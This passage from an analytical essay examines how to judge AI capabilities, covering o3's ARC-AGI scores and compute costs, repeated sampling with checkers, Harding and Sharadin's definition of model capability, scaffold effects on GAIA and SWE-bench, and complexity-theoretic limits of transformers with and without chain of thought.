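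High computation per answer is weak evidence of a missing capability. What counts as high depends on hardware and prices, and a method that needs a lot of computation at one size may still be general. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against dollars per task, on the grounds that true intelligence includes solving problems with minimal resources. That is sensible to measure, but Chollet's definition does not include computation.

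A system that needs enormous experience to learn a skill has still learned it, but the need suggests a gap in its ability to learn. Someone who needed 500 driving lessons can drive, but is a poor prospect for learning to fly a plane. After Xu and Ma trained a Llama 3 model to count one letter, it became worse at counting distinct letters. This looks like a small case of the same problem, since the training gave the model one skill but apparently little understanding that carried over to a related one.

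Steep growth in computation with problem size is the best evidence that a system is not using the structure of a task, provided a more efficient method exists. If the computation needed to add two numbers rises a hundredfold with every digit, the system isn't adding column by column, however well it scores. This test too falls short of defining intelligence. Block considered a definition based on a remark by the AI pioneers Newell and Simon, that intelligence is sensible behaviour produced without an exponential explosion of search. That definition could exclude people because, as Block replied, human thinking may only postpone such explosions long enough for practical purposes.

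### What o3 did with 172 times the computation

The best-known case of a system that critics could call brute force came in December 2024. The ARC-AGI-1 benchmark consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Scores for OpenAI's language models had risen from 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced results for o3, a new reasoning model, on 100 puzzles that were not public:

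| | Limited run | High-compute run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The limited run stayed within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending cap. The other run used about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt on average in both runs, so the extra computation in the expensive run went into more attempts, not longer ones. The added attempts raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

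Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, although his definition might have led him to dismiss it. He said that brute computation alone could not explain it, because nobody could have got these scores by giving GPT-4 more computation. He thought that earlier language models store a huge number of small programs and fetch whichever fits the prompt, but cannot combine them into a new one when a task is unfamiliar. He thought o3 could do this by searching through possible chains of thought for one that described the solution, but stressed that this account of how o3 works was speculation.

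He also declined to call o3 a general intelligence. It still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9 per cent of a public set even with the larger budget. He expected it to score below 30 per cent on a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would score above 95 per cent without practice.

Two facts in the announcement make the result harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Simple programs that enumerate possible rules had also scored up to 50 per cent years earlier, so brute force could already solve a good part of the benchmark. The case for a real advance rests on the puzzles those programs could not solve, and o3 solved many of them with only six attempts each.

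### Why repeated attempts need a checker

Making many attempts can turn a very unreliable model into a fairly reliable system. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. In general, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, so a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts needs about 30,000.

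Those attempts may be better than blind guesses. A ten-by-ten grid with ten possible colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so a model that produces the right one even once in a hundred attempts has excluded nearly all the wrong ones. Needing repeated samples does show that the model is unreliable, but its success rate has to be compared with that of random guessing before anyone calls the method brute force.

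How the number of attempts grows with the length of the task is more revealing. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and has to start again whenever the finished result is wrong, needs an average of 2.7 complete attempts for 100 steps but about 23,000 for 1,000. If the system can check each step before moving on, it has to repeat only about ten of the 1,000 steps. The model is the same in both cases, so the exponential growth comes from how the scaffold uses it, and a better scaffold can remove that growth if the intermediate steps can be checked.

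The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is correct, which is of little use unless the system can identify a correct one. With *p* = 0.01, an average of three of the 300 answers will be correct. Choosing one at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the same as a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer may just select a recurring mistake.

A checker has to be very accurate to solve this. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. The 300 attempts will leave about three right answers and three wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. If the checker accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right about one time in six. More attempts do not help, because the accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion.

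Repeated sampling is therefore most useful where solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise. Aaronson's examples are Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles. The P versus NP question is whether every problem of this sort also has an efficient method of *finding* the solution, and nearly all complexity theorists assume that the answer is no. Aaronson compares the alternative to a world in which anyone who can appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. A model with a perfect checker and a large budget can find these solutions, but only by making many attempts. Some of its success is also due to the checker. If the system is reliable because a program tests its answers, it will be reliable only where somebody can write such a program.

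A computer can test an ordinary program by running it on a puzzle's example grids and checking the output. Chollet believed that o3's candidate solutions were instead instructions in plain language, which only another model could evaluate, and that this model might evaluate them incorrectly on unfamiliar tasks.

Repeated attempts can't solve a problem that the model gets wrong every time, even with a perfect checker. ARC Prize reports that scores typically level off as models spend more time reasoning. We would expect this plateau if some puzzles were beyond a model's ability, although a weak checker could also cause it.

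### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models also spend more computation within a single attempt, by writing longer chains of thought. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which has a model try problems with checkable answers and strengthens whatever led to the right ones. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the first round of this training made models' answers somewhat better at the same length, but that most of the gain came from models becoming able to make good use of chains about 30 times as long.

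Ord based part of this on charts that OpenAI had published for o1, which had no numbers on the horizontal axis. By his reading, letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. Increasing the reinforcement learning by the same factor raised the score only from about 33 to 66 per cent, and he estimated that going from 20 to 80 would have taken 10,000 times as much. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds a cost every time anyone uses the model at that level. He concluded that longer reasoning improves results by giving a model more time, not by making it more intelligent.

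Ord's figures support the claim that performance came to depend heavily on computation per answer, at least in the models he examined. They do not show that the models were using brute force, because a chain of thought can build each step on the one before, and even the school method of addition takes more steps for longer numbers. Using time well may also be part of ability. If a model could not previously do anything useful with 30 times as much text, learning to do so improved the model. Ord's curves also relate computation to the share of problems solved, not to the size of the problems, so they do not show whether the computation needed for a given kind of task grows slowly or explosively with problem size.

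### Does a falling price refute the argument?

By mid-2026, models could score highly on ARC-AGI-1 for far less money than o3 had needed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), a newsletter commentary, put that model above 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and called its cost per task negligible. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model, which Anthropic released that July, scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. Claude Opus 5 got the same score at its two highest levels of reasoning effort, so the extra reasoning no longer improved its result.

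This seriously weakens the argument that o3's price proved its approach led nowhere. Chollet himself had predicted that the price would fall quickly. But the price of a task can fall for several reasons, which affect the brute-force argument differently.

The cost of solving a puzzle can change simply because companies change their prices. ARC Prize has twice recalculated the cost of the December 2024 runs as OpenAI published new price lists, long after the runs had finished. Cheaper chips would have a similar effect. Neither kind of change is evidence that a newer model solves puzzles differently.

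Another possibility is that newer models find the rule more directly and waste fewer attempts. That would be evidence against the critics, because a system that once searched through many candidate rules would now be using the structure of the puzzle. The number of tokens and attempts per puzzle would be better evidence of this than the price.

The remaining explanation is practice. A developer who trains a model on very many puzzles of this kind shifts computation from answering to learning. The resulting model may well solve new ARC puzzles reliably and with little computation, and it would be odd to deny that it has the skill. By Chollet's definition, however, the skill may simply come from experience, and the small amount of computation per puzzle does not show how much experience the model needed.

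The results on ARC-AGI-2 narrow the possibilities a little. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on the benchmark, where Chollet had expected o3 to stay below 30. Memorised answers to the first set of puzzles could not produce that score, since the second set is different. But both sets use the same format of example grids and a hidden rule, so practice with the format could have helped on both. To tell a better method from more practice, researchers would need to know how many such puzzles a model had seen in training, or test it on a kind of task nobody had trained it on.

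## Whether the capability belongs to the model or to the whole system

People who disagree about whether an AI can do something may be referring to different systems. Suppose a model can count the r's in a word only by running Python. Someone who says the AI can count letters may mean the network together with the interpreter, while someone who denies this may mean the network alone. If so, both are right, and they don't disagree about any fact.

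Sometimes the model has an ability that the system lacks. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that can produce a kind of harmful text but runs behind a filter that catches every instance. The model can still produce the text even though the system cannot. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A beginner might create malware with the help of a model that could not create any by itself.

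### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin, too, identify the model by its architecture and weights alone. These define its core function, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The tokenizer is outside this function, and so is the sampling procedure, which turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Both therefore count as scaffolding, so even an ordinary chat with a language model uses a scaffold.

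They call everything outside the core function the *background conditions*. These include the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the prompt, any filters and any program that runs the model's code. They compare these conditions to those in which a man called Kevin inspects vases to tell genuine Ming pieces from forgeries. Kevin may have good or bad light and a long or short time to look, and he may or may not be allowed to pick the vases up, but he is the same Kevin throughout.

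They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, but defend it because it fits how researchers work. Researchers routinely change prompts and sampling procedures and still say they are testing the same model. Even the tokenizer can change. They cite Mirchandani and colleagues, who improved language models' results on the original ARC puzzles by splitting the text into tokens differently.

Harding and Sharadin turn this practice into a general rule, which they call the *fixed-point* perspective. If evaluators keep a scaffold feature the same in every evaluation of a model, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. By the same reasoning, Otto's notebook would be part of Otto, since he always carries it. They conclude that a very complex scaffold, such as a program that chains many calls to a language model, changes the architecture and so creates a new model, which this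 section would call a system.

That conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the rule, which concerns what stays fixed, not what is complex. Each week evaluators may swap out a long program that chains model calls together, while a simple instruction at the top of the prompt may never change.

The rule also makes the boundary depend on what evaluators do. If a company offered a network only with a Python interpreter attached, outsiders could never test the network alone, so for them the interpreter would count as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they think the boundary is a convention. But moving the boundary would only change which claims about the model are true. The network would still be unable to count letters directly, and it could still make a mistake when it needed a count in the middle of another task and didn't call Python.

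### From performance to capability

Deciding whether "it" refers to the model or the whole system doesn't settle what "can" means. Harding and Sharadin develop their answer by examining the problems with simpler ones.

One success is not enough to show that a model has a capability. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random has some chance of answering any question correctly, but it can do very little. A single failure is just as uninformative. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may miss one item because the wording was ambiguous or the scoring program parsed its answer incorrectly, so it defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

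Reliable failure under one set of conditions is not decisive either. Kevin may do badly in a dark room, but he doesn't lose his ability to recognise forgeries when the light goes off. Millière and Rathkopf also use this distinction between competence and performance. It suggests that a model can do X if it reliably does X under *some* background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on machine learning assume a definition like this.

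They reject it because a model can succeed reliably for the wrong reason. Kevin might have seen all the vases before and memorised which are genuine. Or he might be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones, in a collection where every forgery happens to be worn. BERT, an earlier language model, similarly did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues found that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. Its performance fell on examples they wrote to make the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

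Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Once we have settled what counts as doing X, their definition is:

A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, across questions, it reliably succeeds in doing X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

They adapted this from an old analysis of human abilities, according to which a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. They use "trying" as shorthand for the condition about explanation, without claiming that a language model has intentions.

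### What is 23 + 34?

They propose testing whether an output is directed at X by changing the input. The output should change if the new input differs in a way that matters to X, and stay the same if it doesn't.

Their example is a model that is told "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asked "What is 23 + 34?" It answers 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. If we change 23 to 24, the right answer becomes 58 and the model still answers 57, so it fails the first half of the test. If we write "plus" instead of "+", it again answers 57, as it should, so it would have passed if the test had consisted of the second half alone.

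They also consider an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60. If the model picks evenly among the 11 whole numbers, it will answer 57 about one time in 11. Changing 23 to 24 will then usually produce a different output, as the first half of the test requires. But changing "+" to "plus" will usually change the output too, when it should have stayed the same.

| Instruction before the question | Output after changing 23 to 24 | Output after changing "+" to "plus" |
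|---|---|---|
| None, and the model adds | 58 | 57 |
| Output 57 | 57 (fails) | 57 |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes (fails) |

The same method can confirm the rival explanation, that the model is only following the instruction to output 57. If so, changing 57 to another number should change its answer, but replacing "output" with "say" should not.

An output can pass both halves of the test and still be wrong. A model that always gives one too many would answer 58 to the original question and 59 after the change from 23 to 24, and would still answer 58 when "plus" replaced "+". Its answers are failed attempts at addition. The distinction between failed attempts and non-attempts affects scoring, because Harding and Sharadin discard outputs that were not attempts and measure how often the rest succeed. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and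 answers 38 of the other 40 correctly, its success rate is 95 per cent rather than 38. They advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, since a high score on those is weak evidence of how it would do on the others.

Prompts can affect either part of the definition. Giving a model a few solved examples helps it attempt the right task, among other things. They argue that asking for a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed but does not change whether the model attempts the task. So they would say that a model that needs written steps has the ability, even if it fails whenever it has to answer immediately.

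### When the scaffold already has the answer

The definition requires only *some* set of background conditions, and the scaffold is one of them. This looks far too generous, because if a scaffold can contain the solution, almost any model could do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin call such conditions gerrymandered, and give the example of a prompt that lets a model succeed by repeating what the user has just told it. They reply that the explanation clause rules these cases out, because the model is repeating information and not doing X.

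This test works for crude cases. Suppose the scaffold adds "The answer is 57" to every question. The model still answers 57 when we change 23 to 24 in the question, so the output fails the first half of the test. A list of stored sums also fails when we ask for a sum that isn't on it.

A scaffold with a calculator is much harder to rule out with this test. The calculator works out the sum, and the scaffold adds the answer to the prompt before the model receives the question. If we change 23 to 24, the calculator supplies 58 and the model repeats it. If we keep 23 but write "plus" instead of "+", the calculator supplies 57 again, provided it can read the word. The output passes both halves of the test, although the model only copies the calculator's answer.

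We can show that the model is copying by changing the calculator's output. If the scaffold supplies an incorrect sum, 61, and the model answers 61, the number came from the scaffold. Harding and Sharadin's reasoning supports this test, since they say that ruling out a rival explanation requires a change for which the two explanations predict different outputs. But they allow only inputs that the model could meet in deployment, and a working calculator would never supply 61 here, so copying and adding would produce the same answers. The explanation clause therefore excludes the calculator only if evaluators may change what the scaffold provides.

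*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, describes a systematic way of tampering. The method measures success on a task when the model must produce the necessary earlier results itself, when it is given the correct results, and when it is given false ones. Comparing the three scores shows how much of a failure comes from the earlier steps and how easily false information misleads the model. The method works best when the scaffold supplies a step on the way to the answer, because a model given the answer can score perfectly just by copying it.

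Repeating a false answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A person who trusts a faulty calculator will also report its wrong answer, even if she can add. To find out whether she can, we would test her without the calculator.

The definition needs to bar the scaffold from doing the part of the task that the claim is about. With this limit, the Python program is evidence that the model can write a program to count letters, but not that it can count them itself. The limit would still allow the interpreter in Webb's analogy puzzles, where it only counts positions. Designers should also settle on the scaffold before the evaluator chooses the questions, or they could build the answers into it.

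The limit is only as clear as the division of the task into parts. Someone who thinks keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy will say the interpreter did some of the reasoning. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical version of this problem. A harness with a lot of task-specific support may raise a score by contributing part of the solution, and a benchmark that reports only the final result doesn't show how much the harness contributed.

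Who wrote the scaffold also matters. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a relatively small model, write its own harness for text-based games and improve it over a few rounds using feedback from the game. The resulting code prevented every illegal move in 145 games. The researchers then had the model write the whole playing strategy as code, so the model was not called during play. On 16 one-player games, this strategy code earned a higher average reward than two larger models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.2-High.

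The network takes no part in those games, so the scores can't show that it plays them well move by move. But Gemini-2.5-Flash did far more than a model that copies from a calculator, because it wrote the program in the scaffold. The result supports the claim that the model can write strong programs for these games when it gets feedback on its mistakes. The same program in another model's scaffold would score just as well, but that model would deserve no credit.

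*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter test than success under one favourable set of conditions. It defines a capability by a model's *average* performance over a range of questions and prompts, which has to stay well above a baseline and hold up under small changes in wording. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent with one prompt and 5 per cent with 19 others. Its average is 9.5 per cent, which would probably not qualify, whereas Harding and Sharadin would count the model as able if its successes came from real attempts. Averaging makes it harder to rig a result with one special prompt, but it makes Kevin's ability depend on how many of the rooms are dark. The paper partly deals with this by calling an ability *latent* if prompting can bring it out and *absent* if the model would need training.

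### What the test leaves open

Harding and Sharadin allow that changing the input may not settle every case. If two abilities would produce the same behaviour under all background conditions, no behavioural test can tell them apart. They suggest that understanding language and being sensitive to which words occur together may be such a pair. If a dispute about workarounds is over a pair like this, running more test questions will not resolve it.

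Some abilities also allow only one of the two kinds of change. In translation, almost any change to the sentence changes the right output, so we can't run the second half of the test. In other cases, we can't be sure which kind of change we have made. For example, an evaluator who rewords a question to avoid memorised text may not know how much rewording is enough.

They add that behaviour can never fully determine which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to examine and alter the model's internal representations. They also leave open how to test for "trying" in systems that use language models as components. This is a large gap for this dispute, because a scaffolded agent is such a system.

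Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. We would want to say that the model had lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a model has an ability only if some action available to it would lead to the result.

Their distinction between general and *deployment-specific* abilities is more helpful. An auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised can safely employ him to spot forgeries, even though Kevin can't spot them in general. Likewise, a stored reply about "strawberry" would be adequate for a product whose users never ask about any other word.

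### Five models in three scaffolds

Researchers can measure how much the choice of scaffold matters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds, and registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. He used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

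In the simplest scaffold, called ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plans the next steps, carries them out and judges the result. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it in a fresh context. The table gives the share of Level 2 questions that each system answered correctly and, for each level, the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds.

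| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 3.8 |

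Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of the three Claude models at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 3 for Opus, the strongest. At Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap. He offers two explanations and cannot choose between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability on hard questions, or the easy questions may have left strong models too little room to improve.

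These figures exclude 314 runs affected by a software fault, all of them with Claude models. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap at Level 2 from 28 points to 14. But excluding them could make the planning scaffolds look better than they are, if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions.

A more important problem is that ReAct came with different tools. It had an interactive web browser where the others had web search, and it had no text editor. This matters if we want to know whether planning helps, but not if we want to know the effect of the whole scaffold, which includes the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and their Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Starace had predicted this order, although the last two differences could easily be due to chance. So the evidence that strong models remain sensitive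 to the scaffold comes largely from the comparison with ReAct.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode turned off, to limit costs. Models that plan at length by themselves might gain less from a scaffold that makes them plan.

Results from programming suggest that the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Across different scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6. The comparison isn't controlled, and it combines two versions of Opus. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a score of about 74 per cent from a deliberately minimal scaffold, but leaves open how much scaffold a strong model needs.

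### Claims that name only a model

Claude Opus 4.7 answers 56 per cent of GAIA's Level 2 questions with one scaffold and 84 per cent with another, so a report of either score is incomplete unless it names the scaffold. One model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newer benchmark, have also differed greatly between two scaffolds.

Subtracting a standard amount from a model's score cannot correct for the scaffold, because the scaffold's effect varies by model. Moving from ReAct to the planner-then-executor scaffold raised Gemini's score by 17 points and GPT-5.5's by 6, but lowered Haiku's by 7. GPT-5.5 was 7 points ahead of Gemini with ReAct and 4 behind with the planner-then-executor scaffold, though either difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they ran four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks. The ranking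 of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark.

Training ties models and scaffolds together even more closely. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that developers train models with particular harnesses, and recommends that any harness description record the model's version and settings. In the *DCAS* (2026) experiments, every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold it wasn't trained on. A high score in a familiar scaffold may therefore overstate what the model can do in others.

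Evaluators disagree about which scaffold makes a comparison fair. Harding and Sharadin would test each model in the conditions where it does best, because the same prompt may handicap one model and not another. *Claw-Eval* (2026) instead runs 14 models in one scaffold, without adjusting it for any of them, so that differences in engineering don't affect the result. Testing each model in its best conditions better shows what it can do at all. Using a common scaffold shows how models compare in that scaffold, and other researchers can repeat the test.

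A model's success in one scaffold is good evidence that it has a capability, provided the scaffold didn't do the part in question. Failure in one scaffold is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing. An evaluator who had tried Opus only with ReAct would have missed a third of the questions it could answer. To show that a model cannot do something, critics need either failures across a wide range of scaffolds or an argument from its architecture that no permissible scaffold would help.

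Someone who only wants to use a system can avoid much of this by making a claim about the model and harness together. But that claim holds only while both stay the same. *Claw-Eval* points out that companies update their harnesses between releases. A score from the old version may not apply to the new one, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

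## What written steps and outside memory add to a fixed network

According to one theoretical argument, a language model's architecture prevents it from doing certain simple tasks in a single forward pass, however well its developers train it. The same theory shows that the limit disappears once the model can write down intermediate steps and read them back, so both sides of the dispute can cite it.

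Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, using what the layer below computed for each token and the ones before it. Only the layers above can use a layer's results, so a network with 40 layers can carry out about 40 stages of work in sequence. A longer input doesn't add stages, because the network processes the extra tokens in parallel.

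When the model reads back what it has written, its bottom layer can use a result that only the top layer could work out in the previous pass. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain of thought.

### Following five cups

Suppose a street performer has five cups, A to E, in a row and keeps swapping two of them. After *n* swaps, what order are they in? Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use nearly the same example, with balls. Here are three swaps:

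| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Anyone who writes out the order of the five items after each swap needs only the current order and the next swap to write the next line. There are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so each step is easy, no matter how many swaps came before it.

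A model that has to give the final order straight away must combine all *n* swaps within its fixed number of layers. It can handle more than one swap per layer, because it can combine swaps without knowing where the cups are. The first two swaps in the table amount to a single rearrangement, which moves the cup in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. A network could combine neighbouring pairs like this, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take three rounds, and 1,000 would take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with *n*, so a long enough list of swaps would need more rounds than the fixed number of layers can carry out.

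Some similar problems have a shortcut. A network can work out whether a light is on after many flicks of its switch by checking whether the number of flicks is odd, and it can count them all at once. With four cups, the order of the swaps matters, but mathematicians know a more complicated method that still takes a fixed number of rounds. Nobody has found such a method for five or more cups.

Merrill and colleagues show that more useful tasks have the same structure: following a chess game from the start and end square of each move, running code that swaps values, and tracking who holds what in a story. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tests models on videos of the cup game itself and proves that this version belongs to the same class of difficulty.

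### What one pass can compute

Computer scientists make "a fixed number of rounds" precise by using circuits built from simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence. A complexity class groups problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Class | Which problems it contains | Example |
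|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, with extra gates that test whether most of their inputs are on, which lets the circuit count | The light switch; multiplying two numbers |
| NC¹ | Those that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like log *n* | The five cups |
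| L | Those that a computer can solve with working memory that grows like log *n* | Whether two towns are connected by two-way roads |
| NL | Those that a computer could solve with that much memory if it always guessed right when it had a choice | Whether there is a route through one-way streets |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Working out the output of any given circuit |

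Each class includes the ones above it. The step from AC⁰ to TC⁰ is the only one in the list that anyone has proved to be a real increase, since no AC⁰ circuits can solve the light-switch problem at every length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. As Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has even proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC⁰, if it has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with "log precision". With log precision, the digits per number grow only like the logarithm of the input's length, which is just enough to count positions. They saw the limit as a consequence of processing all tokens at once, which also makes transformers suited to training on a huge scale. Any equally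 parallel design will probably have similar restrictions. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for models without a chain of thought still place them inside TC⁰.

David Barrington showed in 1989 that the five-cups problem is *complete* for NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other problem in this family can be converted into it. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is unproven, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem in one pass for every *n*, whatever its weights. This would be an architectural gap in the strict sense. But it concerns an exactly defined problem, and does not directly support the claim that forming a new concept takes more serial steps than a pass contains.

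Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They kept the numbers small by working with remainders after division by a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a log-precision transformer of fixed depth cannot directly answer problems of every size unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. Yet a transformer with five layers for the arithmetic, or four for the equations, can write out the solution line by line without getting wider. When they trained networks on such tasks, those that answered directly mostly scored below 60 per cent. Those trained on worked solutions solved the tasks and also handled longer problems than those they were trained on.

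There is also a limit that needs no unproven assumption, but it has little practical force. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Chen and colleagues about applying a series of functions, each to the result of the last. A transformer with *L* layers cannot apply *L* functions in this way if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads (the components that bring in information from other tokens), *d* is the size of each head and *p* is the number of bits per number. For a single layer the right-hand side is *n*^(1/16). If the left-hand side is 1,000, which is tiny by modern standards, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 10⁴⁸ tokens. With two layers it takes 10⁷⁶⁸.

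### How much a chain of thought adds

The benefit of writing depends on how the number of steps grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what each rate of growth allows:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems in L |
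| In proportion to *n* | All regular languages, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A *regular language* is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading through once. The five cups example qualifies because 120 states are enough. A *context-sensitive language* is one that a machine can recognise with memory proportional to the input's length, if it guesses right whenever it has a choice. The table reflects a general correspondence between transformers and computers. A transformer can imitate *t* steps of a simple computer by writing *t* steps, and a computer can imitate a chain of *t* steps in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps.

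The limits in the table assume log precision. The positive results also assume small changes to the usual design and an idealised form of attention, in which each head divides its attention equally among the positions it selects. They therefore show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that any particular commercial model is one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed instead that the network stores every number with the same fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. One pass can then solve only problems in AC⁰, so it provably cannot solve even the light switch problem when *n* is large enough. With *T* written steps and a width that grows like log *n*, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. With a polynomial number of steps, it can therefore solve any problem in P/poly,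 the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits when each input length can have its own circuit.

Li and colleagues also found that a chain of about log *n* steps adds nothing beyond AC⁰, because such a short chain can take only a few forms. If the model writes ten symbols and chooses each from two options, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A shallow circuit can check them all at once and keep the one in which every symbol is what the model would have written. A chain of 1,000 symbols could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, which is too many to check this way.

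### Why universality proves too much

A long chain of written steps eventually fills the context window, and a scaffold can then provide storage outside the model. In theory, this removes the last limit on what the system can compute. A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

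Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to an external memory. He wrote a set of prompts to serve as the program and did not change the model's weights. The argument depends on the memory because a deterministic model that can read only a limited amount of text has finitely many possible inputs, so by itself it is no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of states. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later removed the need for external memory by letting the model's output grow without limit.

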